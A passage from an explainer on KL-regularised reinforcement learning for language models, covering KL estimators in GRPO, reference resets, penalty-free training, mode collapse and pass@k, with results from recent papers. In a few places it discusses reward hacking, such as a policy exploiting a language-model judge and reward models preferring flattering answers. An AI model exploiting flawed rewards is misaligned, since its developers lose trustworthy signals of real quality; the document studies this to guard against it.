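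The oscillations are also unlikely to be the ones in the theory. At β = 0.1, alternation between rounds requires a fixed point below one half, which in turn requires $p_0$ to be below about two in a billion. Noise is a simpler explanation, since a rate near 50% estimated from 50 samples has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Updates on other questions could also have moved the shared parameters back and forth.

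### How code estimates the penalty

The exact KL divergence is a sum over all possible responses, so training code estimates it from the responses it samples. John Schulman described three common estimators in 2020. In terms of $w = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the factor by which a response's probability has changed, they are

$$k_1 = \ln w, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln w)^2, \qquad k_3 = \frac{1}{w} - 1 + \ln w$$

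The average of $k_1$ over the policy's responses is the KL divergence by definition. $k_3$ has the same average if the policy can produce every response the reference can, because $1/w$ then averages to 1. $k_3$ is 0.193 for a response whose probability has doubled. It is 0.307 for one whose probability has halved, while $k_1$ is negative for that response. Developers often prefer $k_3$ because it is never negative and usually varies less between samples.

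Training, however, needs the gradient of the divergence, and a good estimate of the divergence does not always have the right gradient. An average over the policy's own samples depends on the parameters through both the estimator's value on each response and how often the policy produces that response.

Code can use a KL estimator in two places, and each gives only part of the penalty's gradient. If the code subtracts the estimate from the reward, it treats the estimate as a fixed number, so the gradient includes only the change in which responses appear. If the code adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates through it, the gradient includes only the change in the estimate's value. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that using an estimator in both places gives the correct gradient on fresh samples.

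The next table gives the average gradient from each single placement on samples from the current policy.

| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reverse KL, as intended | Zero |
| k2 | – | Reverse KL, as intended |
| k3 | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Forward KL |

Subtracting $k_1$ from the reward gives the penalised reward used in the earlier sections. Used as a loss, $k_1$ has the gradient $\nabla \ln \pi(y)$, which doesn't depend on the reference and averages to zero. This is equivalent to subtracting β from every response's advantage, a baseline shift that only adds noise. Used as a loss, $k_2$ has the gradient $\ln w\,\nabla \ln \pi(y)$, the same gradient that $k_1$ produces in the reward. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this equivalence and recommends either form.

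GRPO popularised $k_3$ as a loss. Differentiating it and averaging over the policy's responses gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)\nabla \ln \pi(y)\right] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y) = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi)$$

The 1 disappears because log-probability gradients average to zero, and the policy's probability cancels in the remaining term. This leaves the gradient of the forward KL, which averages over the reference's responses instead of the policy's. A developer who writes down the usual objective but trains with $k_3$ as a loss is therefore optimising a different objective.

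### Where the forward KL settles

For a reward with gap Δ, the forward-KL optimum also keeps the reference's proportions within the good and bad sets. The divergence then depends only on $p$, and setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$\Delta = \beta\left(\frac{1-p_0}{1-p} - \frac{p_0}{p}\right)$$

This is a quadratic equation with the solution

$$p = \frac{\Delta - \beta + \sqrt{(\Delta-\beta)^2 + 4\Delta\beta p_0}}{2\Delta}$$

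In the running example, where $p_0$ is 0.2 and Δ is 1, the two penalties give the following optima.

| β | p with reverse KL | p with forward KL | Bad probability with forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.447 | 0.553 |
| 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.653 | 0.347 |
| 0.25 | 0.932 | 0.812 | 0.188 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.922 | 0.078 |
| 0.01 | above 0.9999 | 0.992 | 0.008 |

The two penalties have nearly the same effect when β is large. When β is small, the probability of a bad response under the forward KL is about $\beta(1-p_0)/\Delta$, so cutting β tenfold also cuts this probability about tenfold. The reverse KL divides the reference policy's odds of a bad response by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, so lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes those odds practically zero.

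The forward KL penalises the policy for losing any response that the reference produces. At its optimum, every response keeps at least $\beta/(\beta+R)$ of its reference probability, where $R$ is the reward range. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $R = 1$, this minimum is 1/11, compared with about 1/22,000 under the reverse KL.

A forward-KL penalty holds back initially rare good responses much less than a reverse-KL penalty does. If β is smaller than Δ, the forward-KL optimum gives good responses a total probability above $1 - \beta/\Delta$, however rare they were under the reference. With β = 0.1, Δ = 1 and $p_0$ of one in a million, that probability is 0.9, compared with 0.022 at the reverse-KL optimum. The limit of $R/\beta$ on changes in log-odds doesn't apply to the forward-KL penalty. However, training still has to sample the rare responses before it can reinforce them.

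These calculations treat a response as one action, but in practice the code applies $k_3$ to each token. Shah and colleagues show that this gives the gradient of a forward KL on the next token, averaged over partial responses sampled from the current policy. The figure of 0.922 is right when a single choice at the start determines whether a response is good. Once the policy rarely starts a bad response, the penalty is seldom applied to the tokens that would have followed that start.

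The pull that maintains this balance is also noisy. At β = 0.01, bad responses have about a hundredth of their reference probability, so each one sampled has a weight of about −99 in the $k_3$ gradient. Only 12% of groups of 16 responses would contain a bad one. Liu and colleagues show how poor an estimate $k_3$ can give in a similar situation. Four times, they drew 10,000 samples from a narrow normal distribution to estimate its divergence from a wide one. The true value was 1.13. The $k_1$ averages fell between 1.12 and 1.14, while the $k_3$ averages ranged from 0.66 to 0.98.

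Standard GRPO combines the rescaled reward with $k_3$ as a loss, so we can replace Δ in the forward-KL equation with the rescaled reward gap, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In the running example, $p$ then settles at 0.67 for β = 1 and 0.994 for β = 0.1. With an exact reverse KL at β = 0.1, the growing gap would push $p$ towards 1. The forward KL stops $p$ short of 1 because, as bad responses disappear, its pull grows like $1/(1-p)$, faster than the gap, which grows like $1/\sqrt{1-p}$.

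### Other details that move the balance

The optimum also depends on whether the penalty enters before or after GRPO's division. If the code subtracts β$k_1$ from each reward before normalising, it divides the reward and the penalty by the same number, so the optimum is still the tilted policy. In the running example with β = 1, the probability of a good response then settles at 0.405 instead of 0.681. Liu and colleagues recommend this order because it preserves the balance between reward and penalty that β is meant to set.

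Dividing by the standard deviation can cause problems near that point because it turns even tiny differences in reward into large advantages. In an example from Liu and colleagues, four rewards that alternate between 0.99999 and 1.00001 become advantages of −0.87 and 0.87. They propose setting a minimum for the standard deviation, such as 0.1.

Reusing samples from an older policy introduces another error. The usual correction multiplies by the ratio of new to old probability, and it should apply to the penalty as well as the reward. This happens automatically when the penalty is part of the reward, but a penalty in the loss needs a separate correction, which according to Liu and colleagues most implementations leave out.

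Some code also clips the log ratio to a fixed interval, from −τ to τ, so that a few extreme samples don't dominate. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) shows that a smaller τ reduces sampling noise but creates a mismatch with the intended objective, which more samples don't remove. In the running example, this mismatch can remove the balance between reward and penalty. Suppose the code subtracts the clipped log ratio from the reward, with β = 0.1 and τ = 3. The log ratio of good responses can't exceed $\ln 5$, or 1.61, and clipping keeps that of bad ones at −3 or above. The penalties therefore differ by at most 0.46, which is too little to offset a reward gap of 1, so $p$ keeps rising towards 1.

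### Tests of the estimators

Liu and colleagues compared the loss forms by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 7,300 mathematics problems with β = 0.5 and fresh samples for every update. Runs with $k_1$ as a loss were nearly indistinguishable from runs without a penalty, as expected from its zero average gradient. Both $k_2$ and $k_3$ limited how far the policy moved from the reference. With $k_2$, the policy stayed closer to the reference than with $k_3$, kept slightly more entropy, and had steadier rewards and response lengths.

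Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1, and found that using $k_1$ as a loss often made training unstable. This is consistent with the other result, because a term that averages to zero can still add enough noise to disrupt a run. How much noise it takes will depend on the model and settings.

Subtracting $k_3$ from the reward was worse, and led to partial or complete collapse at every β. A likely reason is that this penalty further reduces the probability of responses that have already become less likely than under the reference policy. For example, a response that has fallen to a hundredth of its reference probability has a $k_3$ of 94, so the code subtracts 94β from its reward and makes it even rarer.

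The two stable choices were $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ as a loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher with $k_1$ than with $k_3$, by a relative 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's relative gain from $k_1$ was larger in mathematics, at 16%, than on the science questions, at 4%. Using $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss, which restores the intended gradient, also beat $k_3$ as a loss alone.

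This is reasonable evidence for the intended gradient, though equal values of β don't mean equally strong penalties. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy under the forward KL leaves far more probability on bad responses than the optimal policy under the reverse KL. Performance improved with both forms as β fell, so some of the difference may come from the penalty's strength rather than its form. Shah and colleagues examined the policies' entropy and forward KL but found no explanation in either.

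### Replacing the reference during training

Developers can also loosen the penalty by replacing the reference with the current policy from time to time. Suppose training reaches the optimum before each replacement, and the reward isn't rescaled. The first stage ends at a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. The second takes this as its reference and multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. After $k$ stages,

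$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum of a single run with penalty weight $\beta/k$. In the running example with β = 1, the probability of a good response rises from 0.2 to 0.405, 0.649, 0.834 and 0.932 over four stages, ending at the value we found for β = 0.25.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive the same result and show that resets have a further effect in practice. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts using a learned reward, with a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They replaced the reference policy every 200 steps. The table gives the share of summaries that the larger reward model scored above a reference summary.

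| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets gave a large improvement in three of the four cases. With Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched them. Keeping the original reference and dividing β by the stage number worked better than a fixed β, but not as well as resets. After 1,200 steps, training with resets at β = 0.3 and without them at β = 0.06 reached a similar learned reward, but the true reward was much higher with resets. Ackermann and colleagues think this is because resets steer training towards regions where the learned reward is more accurate.

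The equivalence they tested assumes a reverse KL, but their code put the penalty in the loss. If the estimator was $k_3$, resets and a smaller β would lead to different optima. With a forward KL and β = 1, each full stage replaces $p$ by its square root, so four stages take the running example to 0.904, compared with 0.812 for one run at β = 0.25. This could explain part of a difference in how far the policy moves, but it wouldn't by itself explain a higher true reward at a similar learned reward.

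The benefit also didn't carry over consistently to a second task, following general instructions from AlpacaFarm. Resets scored higher than a fixed reference with a 0.5-billion-parameter model (17.4% against 16.9%), but lower at 1.5 billion (27.1% against 27.6%) and 3 billion (49.2% against 52.8%).

### Training without a penalty

Developers disagree about whether to keep the penalty. Shah and colleagues report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 followed GRPO in using $k_3$ as a loss, while the DAPO recipe dropped the penalty to encourage exploration and save memory. Computing the penalty requires a second copy of the model. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams also dropped it, to let the policy move further from the base model, whereas the Kimi team kept it for stability.

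Liu and colleagues describe ProRL, a recipe for long training runs, as using $k_2$ as a loss and periodically resetting the reference, which keeps the stabilising effect without the loss of performance that led others to remove the penalty. Lambert lists recipes from 2026 that have no penalty, which suggests that people have continued to remove it. All these recipes date from 2025 and 2026 and are for tasks where a program can check most answers.

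With β = 0, nothing in the objective stops $p$ short of 1 on a prompt where the policy sometimes succeeds. GRPO's division even speeds up the approach. With natural gradients and exact statistics, the success rate follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

In the running example, this reaches $p = 1$ after 2.21 units of time. With unscaled rewards, $p$ would be only 0.70 by then and would approach 1 without reaching it.

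In a real run, the samples limit $p$ well before that. Once $p$ is 0.99, 85% of groups of 16 responses contain only successes, and these groups have as little effect as groups that contain only failures. The length of the run, the learning rate and conflicts between prompts that share parameters also affect $p$. Clipping slows each update but doesn't limit the total change, because the ratios for each new batch are computed relative to the latest policy.

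When all the responses in a group get the same reward, a KL penalty in the loss is the only term that changes the policy, and it pulls the policy back towards the reference. Removing the penalty therefore ends this pull on prompts where the policy always succeeds or never does.

How well this works depends on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with and without a penalty on GSM8K, once with a rule that checked the answer and once with a small language model as judge. On AlpacaFarm, they used a learned reward model. The GSM8K figures are accuracies on test problems, and the AlpacaFarm figures are how often another language model preferred the trained model's response to a reference response.

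| Task and training reward | Model size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| GSM8K, rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K, language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| GSM8K, language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
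| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

When the rule supplied the reward, dropping the penalty helped the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. β was not tuned for GSM8K, so a weaker penalty might have hurt performance less. With rewards that a policy can exploit more easily, training without the penalty gave worse results than training with it in every case, and it left the larger model trained against the judge far below its starting performance.

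The penalty can also keep training stable when samples are out of date. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on arithmetic puzzles with responses from policies several updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, but using either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ as a loss stabilised it. With fresh samples, on a task that involved predicting the behaviour of code, training without a penalty did best.

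The stabilising penalty had a weight of only 0.005, and the training method did not divide rewards by their standard deviation. With a reward gap of 1, the reverse-KL optimum at that weight adds 200 to the log-odds, and the forward-KL optimum leaves bad responses with a probability below 0.5%, so neither form of the penalty would noticeably limit $p$ at the end of training. The benefit must therefore come from how the penalty affects individual updates.

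## Which of the good responses gain probability?

Two policies can be equally likely to give a good response and still differ greatly in variety. At β = 0.25 in the running example, the tilted policy gives A a probability of 0.699 and B 0.233. A policy that gave A 0.932 and never produced B would have the same $p$. Researchers call a severe loss of variety mode collapse. A mode is a response, or a group of similar responses, that a distribution makes especially likely. Researchers disagree about whether the training objective itself causes mode collapse.

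### How small reward differences grow

If A and B earn the same reward, the optimum keeps them at the reference's ratio of 3 to 1 for every β. If B earns 0.1 more than A, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = 3\,e^{-0.1/\beta}$$

| β | Ratio of A to B | A's share of the good probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.71 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 2.01 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 52% |
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.00014 | 0.014% |

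B becomes more likely than A when β falls below $0.1/\ln 3$, or about 0.091. At β = 0.01, A has almost no probability, although it's nearly as good as B and was three times as likely under the reference policy.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, base their argument on this ratio. With β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two initially equally likely responses about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. When rewards are equal, the optimum never raises the probability of a rare good response relative to that of a common one, however small β is. They conclude that we should expect a loss of variety when training solves the problem correctly.

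A small simulation tested this reversal with two groups of responses. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference policy, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts a reversal at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. The trained policy preferred the first group at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10, which is consistent with the prediction.

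A forward-KL penalty reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because it still favours a response with a slightly higher reward. In the example with B at 1.1 and β = 0.01, A keeps about 1.5% of the probability under the forward KL and 0.014% under the reverse KL.

### Two meanings of collapse

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It argues that the tilted policy gives some probability to every response that has some under the reference. "Collapse" here means that some responses drop to a probability of exactly zero. GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a policy has kept its variety only if all high-reward responses have high probability.

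Both mathematical claims are correct. At β = 0.01, A's probability is above zero, but we would see A only about once in 7,300 responses. The guarantee of a non-zero probability therefore has little practical value at small β.

The stricter standard also has a drawback. If the reference gives one good response a thousand times as often as another and both earn the same reward, the optimum keeps that ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of the objective, even though training to the optimum leaves the variety within the good set unchanged.

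A fall in entropy doesn't show which of these has happened. In the running example, the reference has an entropy of 1.06 nats. Removing C and D while keeping A and B at a ratio of 3 to 1 lowers it to 0.56, even though the good responses are as varied as before. To detect collapse among the good responses, researchers have to measure variety within that set alone.

Without a penalty, every split between A and B is equally good. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, state that every optimum of the unpenalised objective puts all its probability on a single correct response. This is too strong, because their proof relies on a linear function on the set of probability distributions reaching its maximum at a corner, and the function can also reach that maximum along a whole edge, such as the one between A and B. The path of training determines which of these optima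 a run approaches.

Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 when they trained it with GRPO. Their measure of overconfidence also rose, from 0.312 to 0.362, so some of the added confidence was in wrong answers.

### Paying more for rare good responses

If equal rewards preserve the reference's ratio, a developer can change the ratio by making the rewards unequal. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It leaves rewards below a threshold τ unchanged. Among the responses at or above the threshold, it picks an anchor $z$, usually the one most likely under the reference, and gives every other response $y$ in that group the reward

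$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

In the running example, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. At β = 1, B's reward rises to $1 + \ln 3$, or 2.10. At the optimum, A and B then each have probability 0.252, so $p$ rises from 0.405 to 0.505.

Substituting the new reward into the penalised reward shows what the method does:

$$\bar r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = r(z) + \beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \beta \ln \pi(y)$$

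The reference probability of $y$ cancels. For responses above the threshold, the KL penalty becomes an entropy bonus, which favours an even spread. This works well for a short list of valid answers but is riskier for open-ended text. Suppose a million rambling but acceptable answers each have a reference probability of $10^{-9}$. The reference policy produces one of them only once in a thousand responses, but at MARA's optimum each is as likely as A. Real training would sample few of them, so a run would probably stop long before reaching that optimum.

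In the clearest test, Qwen2.5-3B was asked to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. Many MARA runs learned to give both about equally often. The optimum for equal rewards keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless 2 was already very rare, its near-disappearance under the ordinary penalty must be partly due to the path training took.

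On creative questions, the benefit was smaller. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with a learned reward and scored it with a second reward model.

| Method | Score from second reward model | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO, a similar method | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
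| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version differs clearly from the others. GRPO and RLOO had barely lowered the count, so there was little collapse to correct. Semantic diversity fell with every method, including MARA.

### When the model cannot represent the optimum

A real network may be unable to represent the conditioned reference, which the tilted policy approaches as β falls. Dymetman explains why a small β then favours policies that concentrate on a few good responses. For two policies π and π′ with good-response probabilities $p$ and $p'$,

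$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = (p' - p) - \beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi', \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

As β shrinks, any advantage in $p$ eventually outweighs the difference in KL. The optimal policy is then the representable one with the highest $p$, even if it's far from the conditioned reference. A network can easily memorise one correct answer, because it only needs to make each next token nearly certain. Spreading probability correctly over all good answers is harder, because the choices at many positions have to be consistent with each other.

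Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. Of the 27 possible sequences, the nine whose first and last tokens match count as good. The reference produces a good sequence about 35% of the time. The policy's probabilities for the third token depend only on the second token, so it can't represent the conditioned reference. He computed the objective and its gradient exactly and trained the policy, starting from the reference, at different values of β.

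| β | Entropy in nats | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many others |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The entropy falls from about 3.1 with a strong penalty to 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for the conditioned reference. At β = 0.2, the policy makes the first and last tokens match simply by copying the previous token each time.

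The limited memory explains the drop from nine good sequences to three, but not the drop from three to one. If a policy of this kind always gives a good sequence, the second token must determine the first, so the policy can cover at most three sequences, one for each value of the second token. It could give 000, 111 and 222 in the reference's proportions and still be right every time. This policy has a smaller KL divergence than one that always gives 000, so it scores higher at every β. The drop from three sequences to one must therefore come from gradient ascent settling on a worse solution.

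A further experiment supports this explanation. When Dymetman let the third token depend on both earlier ones, the policy could represent the conditioned reference, but it still collapsed when trained from the reference at a small β. He attributes this to the steep early gradient towards higher $p$, which moves the policy to a narrow solution before it can reach the broad one. Starting instead from a policy trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Developers might therefore preserve more variety by lowering β gradually.

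He also looked for the limited policy closest to the conditioned reference in forward KL. This policy kept far more variety but gave a good sequence only 39% of the time. With so little memory, the policy can't be both reliable and varied. Whether large language models face a similarly severe trade-off is unclear, because they can condition on everything they have written so far.

### Is expected reward itself the cause?

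Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute mode collapse to the objective of maximising average reward. They argue that collapse is inevitable, whatever the exploration strategy, regularisation or optimiser, because ordinary gradients raise the probability of a common outcome faster than that of an equally good but rarer one.

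Without a penalty, the effect can be large. Solving the running example exactly for ordinary gradients gives the following path.

| Good-response probability p | Ratio of A to B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 0.073 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 0.039 |
| 0.99 | 104 | 0.009 |

By the time $p$ reaches 0.9, B is less likely than it was before training, even though every B response earned the full reward. The ratio keeps growing, but only roughly in proportion to training time raised to the two-thirds power, because the advantages shrink as $p$ approaches 1. Sinha and colleagues describe exponential growth, which would require the advantages to stay large.

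The theorem establishes a strong tendency in runs that use ordinary gradients and little or no KL penalty, but it doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. It contains no KL term, and with a penalty the ratio eventually returns to 3. The optimiser also matters, since exact natural gradients keep the ratio at 3 throughout.

Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides an outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. The gradient is then

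$$\sum_o \pi(o)\,\frac{r(o)}{\pi(o)}\,\nabla \ln \pi(o) = \nabla \sum_o r(o) \ln \pi(o)$$

because the method treats the divisor as a fixed number. If rewards are non-negative, the right-hand sum is largest when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In the running example, that gives A and B one half each and removes C and D.

When rewards are graded, making probabilities proportional to reward can keep $p$ low. If one outcome earns 1 and a thousand others earn 0.01, the best outcome ends with probability 1/11. The method is therefore best suited to tasks where poor outcomes earn almost nothing.

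The method estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the sampled group, so it needs a rule for when two responses have the same outcome. If every response counts as a different outcome, all the frequencies are equal and the scaling changes nothing. If only one final answer is correct and the rule compares final answers, all successes receive the same larger reward, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the increase. The method can help only when a prompt has several distinguishable good outcomes.

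HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a model lists as many valid hypotheses as it can, fits this description. Sinha and colleagues measured the share of the valid hypotheses that each trained model found, averaged over five runs.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional shapes | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean rules | 9.5% | 60.7% |

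These are large gains, and the comparison runs also had a KL penalty towards the starting model. But the causal-graph result depends on the settings. Across 15 combinations of group size and minimum probability estimate, the method found between 17.6% and 43.9% of the valid graphs, and the headline figure is the highest of these.

Both this method and MARA also improved a system that designs drug-like molecules, but the gains are hard to compare because the unmodified system performed very differently in the two papers. In Sinha and colleagues' tests on one task, it found only one molecule scoring above 0.80 in 5,000 evaluations. In GX-Chen and colleagues' tests on a task with the same name, it found 100 in about 1,400 evaluations. The set-ups must have differed, and a weak baseline would exaggerate a new method's benefit.

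### Strategies instead of single responses

The exact wording of a proof rarely matters, so a loss of variety is more serious if it removes whole methods of solving problems. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, assign two responses to the same strategy if reinforcing one also reinforces the other, and if updates on other responses affect both in nearly the same way. They measure this with inner products of the responses' log-probability gradients. On a set of maths problems, responses that used the same recognisable method were much more strongly linked than those that used different methods.

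Models from the Qwen and Phi families were trained with five recipes: GRPO, two variants of it, and GRPO with either a KL penalty or a penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative. In every case, accuracy first rose and later fell abruptly. Tests with prompts that suggested particular methods indicated that the models could no longer use some of them. Before accuracy fell, a measure of how closely the sampled responses' gradients point in the same direction rose above its normal range.

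They explain the fall with two theorems. The first is that, under assumptions about the learning rate and response length, training concentrates nearly all the probability for a prompt on one strategy. The second is that high accuracy requires the model to keep a minimum number of usable strategies. Concentration alone need not lower accuracy, because a policy that always uses one correct method on a prompt has $p = 1$ there. Accuracy can fall only if the favoured method fails on other prompts or if training damages the method.

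A third theorem shows that, under the KL penalty, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on one strategy if that strategy's reward exceeds every other's by a large enough multiple of β. The theorem treats each strategy's reward as fixed. If that reward is a success rate, the result can differ sharply from the optimum over individual responses. Suppose the reference policy uses two methods equally often, one right 90% of the time and the other 80%. At β = 0.01, treating these rates as fixed rewards makes the better method about 22,000 times as likely as the other. The optimum over individual responses keeps the correct answers from both methods, so the ratio is only 9 to 8. Collapse onto the better method therefore depends on whether the model can learn to use the weaker one more reliably.

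In their remedy, Mesh Learning, another language model first writes several suggested methods for each training problem. The policy samples a separate group of responses for each suggestion, and an added term keeps any one strategy from improving much faster than the rest. Accuracy was up to 13.4 percentage points higher than the baselines for Qwen and 11.5 for Phi. The suggestions come from outside the policy, so some of the improvement may reflect new information rather than better balance between strategies.

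### Minority preferences

When β is small, the optimal policy can almost stop giving responses that a minority of labellers prefer. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer response X to response Y, and the reference policy gives both equally often. The Bradley–Terry reward difference is $\ln(7/3)$, or 0.85, so at the optimum the odds of X over Y are $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$. At β = 1, the policy gives Y 30% of the time, which matches the share of labellers who prefer it. At β = 0.1, it gives Y about once in 4,800 responses.

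Xiao and co-authors called this "preference collapse" in 2024. They regard it as a bias in the algorithm, because it occurs even if the reward model predicts the labellers' choices perfectly. The reference policy is a second source of bias. If it favours X over Y by 3 to 1, the trained policy gives Y only 12.5% of the time at β = 1. Xiao and co-authors propose a different regulariser, under which the optimal policy matches the labellers' proportions.

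Whether a policy should match those proportions depends on why the labellers disagree. Some of the 30% may have made a mistake or seen little difference between the responses. If the minority is wrong on a factual question, there is no benefit in giving their answer 30% of the time.

If the disagreement reflects real differences in taste or values, the minority has a stronger claim to its preferred response, but random answers are a crude way to meet that claim. If users split 70/30 like the labellers, a policy that matches those proportions gives 58% of users the response they prefer, while a policy that always gives X does so for 70%. Matching gives the minority its preferred response some of the time, but a model that asked or inferred what each user wanted could serve both groups better.

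### One attempt and many attempts

Researchers often test for lost variety by giving a model several attempts at each problem. The chance that at least one of $k$ independent responses is good, known as pass@k, is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

On a single prompt, pass@k (the probability that at least one of k independent samples is good) depends only on $p$, the total probability of good responses. If training moves all the probability of good response B to good response A, pass@k doesn't change. A policy can therefore lose most of the variety in its good responses without lowering its pass@k on that prompt.

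Average pass@k over many prompts can fall while average $p$ rises. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average success in one attempt rises from 10% to 45%, but average success in 100 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 55%. This could happen if the model learned to use one method everywhere and that method worked on only one of the problems.

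At the exact optimum for a binary reward, $p$ rises on every training prompt that the reference sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so pass@k rises too. If pass@k falls below the starting model's, the cause must be unfinished or noisy training, shared parameters, or prompts outside the training set. A smaller gain at large k can occur even at the exact optimum. In the running example, raising $p$ from 0.2 to 0.932 adds 73 percentage points to success in one attempt but only 3 points to success in 16, which was already 97%.

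The evidence is mixed. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) summarises recent studies as showing that reinforcement learning reliably improves a model's success rate when it gets one attempt, but often doesn't improve it as much when the model gets many. Dymetman cites three studies in which success over many attempts fell, sometimes below the starting model's. A common interpretation is that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without teaching it new ones.

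In programming experiments by Decugis and colleagues, by contrast, GRPO raised the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts by about 10 percentage points for the smaller model and 15 for the larger one. Many-attempt success therefore need not fall, although these gains don't show that the models learned new methods. The starting models may have been able to solve the additional problems too, but less than once in 100 attempts.

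Guessing is also more likely to succeed when a model gets many attempts. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right answer 63% of the time. A trained model that guesses less can lose some of this advantage without losing the ability to reason. Programming tests are usually much harder to pass by chance, which may be one reason the results differ.

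The choice of training objective also affects success over many attempts. Dymetman reports that Kruszewski and co-authors trained models to match the conditioned reference directly, using a family of divergences that lie between forward and reverse KL. Divergences closer to forward KL gave more variety but less precision. He also cites Li and co-authors, who found that forward-KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties improved success both on a single attempt and over many. However, Huang and colleagues saw a late collapse with a Jensen–Shannon penalty, which suggests that such gains may not last through a long run.

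## What happens when the reward misjudges responses?

A checker may accept wrong answers, and a reward model may score a flattering answer above a correct one. Training on such rewards does harm even if the optimisation works as intended. From here on, the good set contains the responses that are actually good, whatever reward they receive.

### When does p rise?

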